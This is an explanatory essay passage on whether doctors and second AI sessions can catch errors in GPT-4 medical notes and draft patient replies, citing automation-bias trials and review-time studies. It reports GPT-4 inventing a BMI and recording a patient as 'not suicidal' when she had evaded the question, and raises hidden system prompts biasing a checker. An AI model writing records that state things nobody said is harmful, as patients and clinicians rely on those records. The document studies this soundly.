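Besides agreeing on a wrong answer, two sessions can disagree when neither has made a factual error. In Kohane's growth hormone case, GPT-4 recommended treatment when acting as an endocrinologist and advised against it when acting as the insurer's employee.

Kohane told Lee on the Microsoft Research podcast that growth hormone treatment costs tens of thousands of dollars a year and adds only a couple of inches over many years for a child without a deficiency. A family might think the extra height is worthwhile even if an insurer doesn't. A second session can't settle this by looking for mistakes, because the answer depends on whose interests come first.

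This complicates the use of an AI verifier, because somebody has to instruct it. Kohane worried that roles like these could end up in system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and users usually don't see. An insurer's verifier could object to expensive treatments and a clinic's could approve them, both with good reasons, so the doctor reading the verdict would need to know who wrote the instructions. The same effect can be helpful when used openly, because a doctor can ask one session for the case in favour of a treatment and another for the case against.

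### Making the check more independent

Lee's defenders can answer the objection about blind spots by changing what the second session is, what it reads or what it has to do.

The most obvious change is to use a different model as the checker, since it is less likely to favor the first model's style. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, including stock phrases from medical notes, so two models may still share some errors. Buyers should ask how well such a checker catches mistakes the first model really made, since planted errors may be easier to find.

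Access to the patient's record would help a checker judge whether each fact was true, whereas Lee asked whether it appeared in the transcript. Meg's weight was on the scale and her diagnoses were probably in her chart. A checker with the chart could confirm the diagnoses and might have found a weight that did not fit a BMI of 14.8. But a hospital record can be very long, and a checker can overlook the relevant page just as the writer did.

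The simplest change is to ask a narrower question. In pilot tests, Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 did better when they asked it to do something specific, such as identify errors, than when they asked it for a review. Lee's question about Meg was already quite specific, but it covered the whole note at once. A stricter version would ask which line of the transcript supports each statement, one statement at a time. No line supports "denies feeling suicidal," the BMI, or the discussion of hospitalization.

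The model might invent a supporting line, but ordinary software can search the transcript for the exact words. Software can also calculate a BMI. Neither step uses a language model, so neither has the same weaknesses.

To find omissions, the check has to go from the transcript to the note, confirming that each finding was recorded. Lee did not ask for this in his prompt. It would have turned up Meg's blood pressure and pulse, which were missing from the first note, and the electrolytes missing from the second.

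## Can doctors catch the mistakes by reviewing the output?

Lee always wants a person to make the final check, whatever a second session finds. In the book, Lee and colleagues write that the model should stay "subordinate to the judgment, experience, and empathy of human doctors". Lee asked GPT-4 whether it was wise to use it for medical notes. It replied that doing so was unwise without a professional to supervise it, and he agreed wholeheartedly. The reply is weak evidence, because Lee's question had already called GPT-4's hallucinations "concerning".

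In the journal report, Lee and colleagues distinguish fact-checking from proofreading. Proofreading means reading the note and stopping at anything that looks wrong, while fact-checking means comparing each statement with the transcript, the patient's chart or a memory of the visit. The difference matters in a busy clinic because fact-checking can take as long as writing the note.

### The note Lee approved

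After its public release, GPT-4 wrote a new note on Meg, the underweight runner. The note gives her blood pressure, pulse and height correctly and has no invented BMI. But it records her as "not suicidal", although Meg had avoided the question. Lee writes that the note "looks fine, and indeed it is", then asks how anyone could tell without reviewing it really carefully.

A careful review would also have found that the note gives neither a weight nor a BMI, although the clinician had put Meg on the scale. A page later, Lee writes that this type of note has to include the BMI. GPT-4 didn't ask the doctor for Meg's weight, which Lee says Davinci3 should have done instead of making up a number.

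Lee was looking for errors in this example and still approved the note. "Not suicidal" is easy to miss because it appears among true statements, is written in doctors' usual clipped style, and is what a reader expects. But Lee is not a physician and wasn't in the room. The clinician who asked Meg might have remembered that she didn't answer. One approved note can't show how often doctors would miss such a line.

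The book's fictional prologue contains a similar slip, presumably made by the authors. A hospital doctor tells GPT-4 that her patient has myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The reply describes trial results for melanoma, a skin cancer, and neither the doctor nor the nurse beside her notices. The wrong word was still in the book's review copy.

### Do trained doctors follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomized trial of this bias in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically.

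Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, alongside their usual references. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

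Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. The gap after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the planted errors did no harm in the other three cases, a 14-point average loss over all six cases means an average loss of about 28 points in the three flawed ones. The doctors also didn't have to read the advice, and about 70 percent chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

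Since both groups had access to AI, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The review also reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, which is a problem for reviewers who only have time to proofread.

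Experience helps doctors catch mistakes, but only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

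| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were categories on a standard scale, not prose. Fluent, confident text might make the bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

Kohane trusts doctors to judge a chatbot's answers. The doctors in Pakistan were free to do so, but their accuracy still fell. Kohane's view may fit specialists better, since they know their field and their patients. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of those mammograms.

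Two common remedies, training doctors to use AI and showing them the model's reasoning, have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites studies in which doctors may have gained more from AI after being taught to use it, but the course in Pakistan did not protect doctors from bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a biased answer often failed to improve their own diagnosis or made it worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. They also tended to rate the biased answers lower, so some apparently sensed a problem but could not correct for it. The estimates in that study are very imprecise.

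### Errors in draft replies to patients

Reviewing a draft is a different task from diagnosing a written case. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review drafts in a 2025 simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-written reply to edit and "send". Four of the replies contained serious errors.

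Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft reply misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty replies unedited. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five doctors flagged the reply about the child, and only one caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts and 75 percent thought them safe to use.

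Proofreading would catch a misspelled medicine if the reader knew the right spelling. The mistake in the reply about the child is harder to catch because nothing in the reply looks wrong. Stomach bugs are common, and the advice would suit most children who have one. To see the danger, the doctor has to read the parent's message and work out a diagnosis before reading the draft.

The simulation was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies, which may have made them less careful. But four faulty drafts out of 18 is a high rate, and Biro and colleagues suggest that people grow less watchful as a system becomes more reliable. Doctors who rarely see errors could therefore miss a larger share of them.

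A better model can still make patients safer, even if doctors check its drafts less carefully. If doctors already miss two thirds of the errors, missing all of them would increase the number in the sent messages by half. A model that makes half as many errors would therefore leave fewer in those messages even if doctors stopped reading the drafts, and patients would be safer as long as the errors were no more serious.

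Doctors also seem choosier in practice than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In hospital pilots, doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all of those they used needed editing. But a doctor who edits a draft to shorten it or soften its tone may still leave a medical error in place.

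### Does reviewing take longer than writing?

Christopher Longhurst, the chief clinical and innovation officer at UC San Diego Health, expected GPT's draft replies to patients' messages to save his doctors time. In Lee, Murray and Longhurst's *The reality of generative AI in the clinic*, an episode of Lee's 2025 podcast, he said of that expectation, "I was wrong." His hospital was one of the first two in the United States to put GPT into its record system to draft these replies. The software gives the model the patient's message and a list of the patient's problems, medicines and past treatment.

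A busy primary care doctor there might receive 30 messages a day and spend about 30 seconds on each, or 15 minutes in all. Replies still took about 30 seconds with the drafts, but they were more empathetic and two to three times longer, and the doctors said the work was less mentally tiring. Kohane, too, said in 2025 that the time savings from AI were unclear.

In thirty seconds, a doctor reading at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute can read 120 words, including both the patient's message and the draft. That leaves no time to open the chart. Longhurst said his hospital had seen very few hallucinations, but a doctor reviewing drafts this quickly would probably miss some.

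He also gave an example of a proper check. A patient wrote that he was thinking about giving up marijuana, and the draft recommended a California helpline for people who want to quit. The doctor had never heard of the helpline, so he looked it up online and found that it existed. The patient got better information than the doctor would have given alone, but only after the doctor did extra work.

More recent evidence, however, suggests that editing an AI draft may take doctors longer than writing the message themselves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors in a large rural health system. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. Sarah Preum, one of the lead researchers, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think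 like one". Because the study compared texts, it measured time only indirectly.

The tool could also improve replies to patients, even if it saves no time. Longhurst described the reply a patient would otherwise get as two sentences or a stock phrase saying that the results are normal. A longer and kinder answer in the same 30 seconds is an improvement if it is correct. But a hospital that buys the tool to save time will be tempted to cut the review.

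### When doctors overrule a correct answer

Lee's rule assumes that a doctor's review improves the result. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that such review might make care worse. Medical Economics reports two of the essay's reasons: experts often override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Medical Economics also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

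*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early sign of this from a 2024 trial with GPT-4. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to the model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

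Suppose a model's answers are right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong answers but overturns a share r of the right ones. The share of correct answers after the review is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c,

so the review helps only if (1 − a)c is larger than ar. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer catches a third of its errors, as in the simulation with draft replies, the review adds 3.3 points at best. It does harm once the reviewer overturns more than about 3.7 percent of the right answers. With a model that is right 99 percent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.3 percent.

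The argument is strongest for diagnosis from a written case, where the doctor and the model have the same information, and much weaker for medical notes. Meg's clinician had seen the number on the scale and heard Meg avoid the question about suicide, so the clinician could correct the note in ways that no model working from the transcript could.

*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* reports on a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, who prefer to ask whether a doctor with AI reasons better than a doctor without it. That is an easier standard to meet than outperforming the AI alone, but doctors with AI did not clearly meet even that standard in the 2024 trial.

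### Rules that depend on a reviewer

Hospitals and lawmakers have nevertheless made human review a standard safeguard. At UC San Diego, the doctor can edit the draft or start a blank message, but there is no button to send the draft unchanged. If the doctor edits the draft, the software adds a note to the patient that the message was generated automatically and that their doctor reviewed and edited it.

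Longhurst said this practice led a state lawmaker to propose Assembly Bill 3030, California's law on disclosing AI in messages to patients. As enacted, the law exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. It therefore treats review as a substitute for disclosure, although a doctor can skim a draft and miss a dangerous error. Labeling a message as reviewed could even make the patient less cautious.

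AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in the loop works only if people review AI's output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. The physician Danielle Bitterman told TechTarget that a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution". She also wants systems that monitor the models' quality, and training for the clinicians who supervise the models.

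These critics would keep the review, but they object to treating a doctor's approval as proof that the text is correct. A hospital could test its reviewers by planting known errors in practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Patients with no one to review the answer

Lee expected most of GPT-4's users to have no medical education. In his foreword to Lee's book, Altman writes that people were already asking GPT-4 for health advice for themselves and their families. When Lee asked about diabetes drugs, GPT-4 repeatedly told him to consult a healthcare provider, which is sensible advice for someone who has one. But Bill Gates, in his endorsement of the book, hopes that AI will help people who never get to see a doctor, and they can't follow Lee's rule that a professional should review the output.

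Patients can check some things better than a doctor can. Meg would know whether she had said that she wasn't suicidal, and most people know which medicines they take. But patients usually can't check the medical reasoning. A parent who reads that a child has a stomach bug is less likely to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis than the 20 doctors in the simulation, 15 of whom did not flag it.

People without a doctor may otherwise have only a web search or no advice at all, so requiring the same review as in a supervised clinic could deny them real help. Whether an unchecked answer leaves them better off depends on what they do with it. A worried parent who goes to a hospital because of the answer could save their child's life, but one who was about to leave for the hospital and decides to wait until morning puts the child in more danger than if the parent had never asked.
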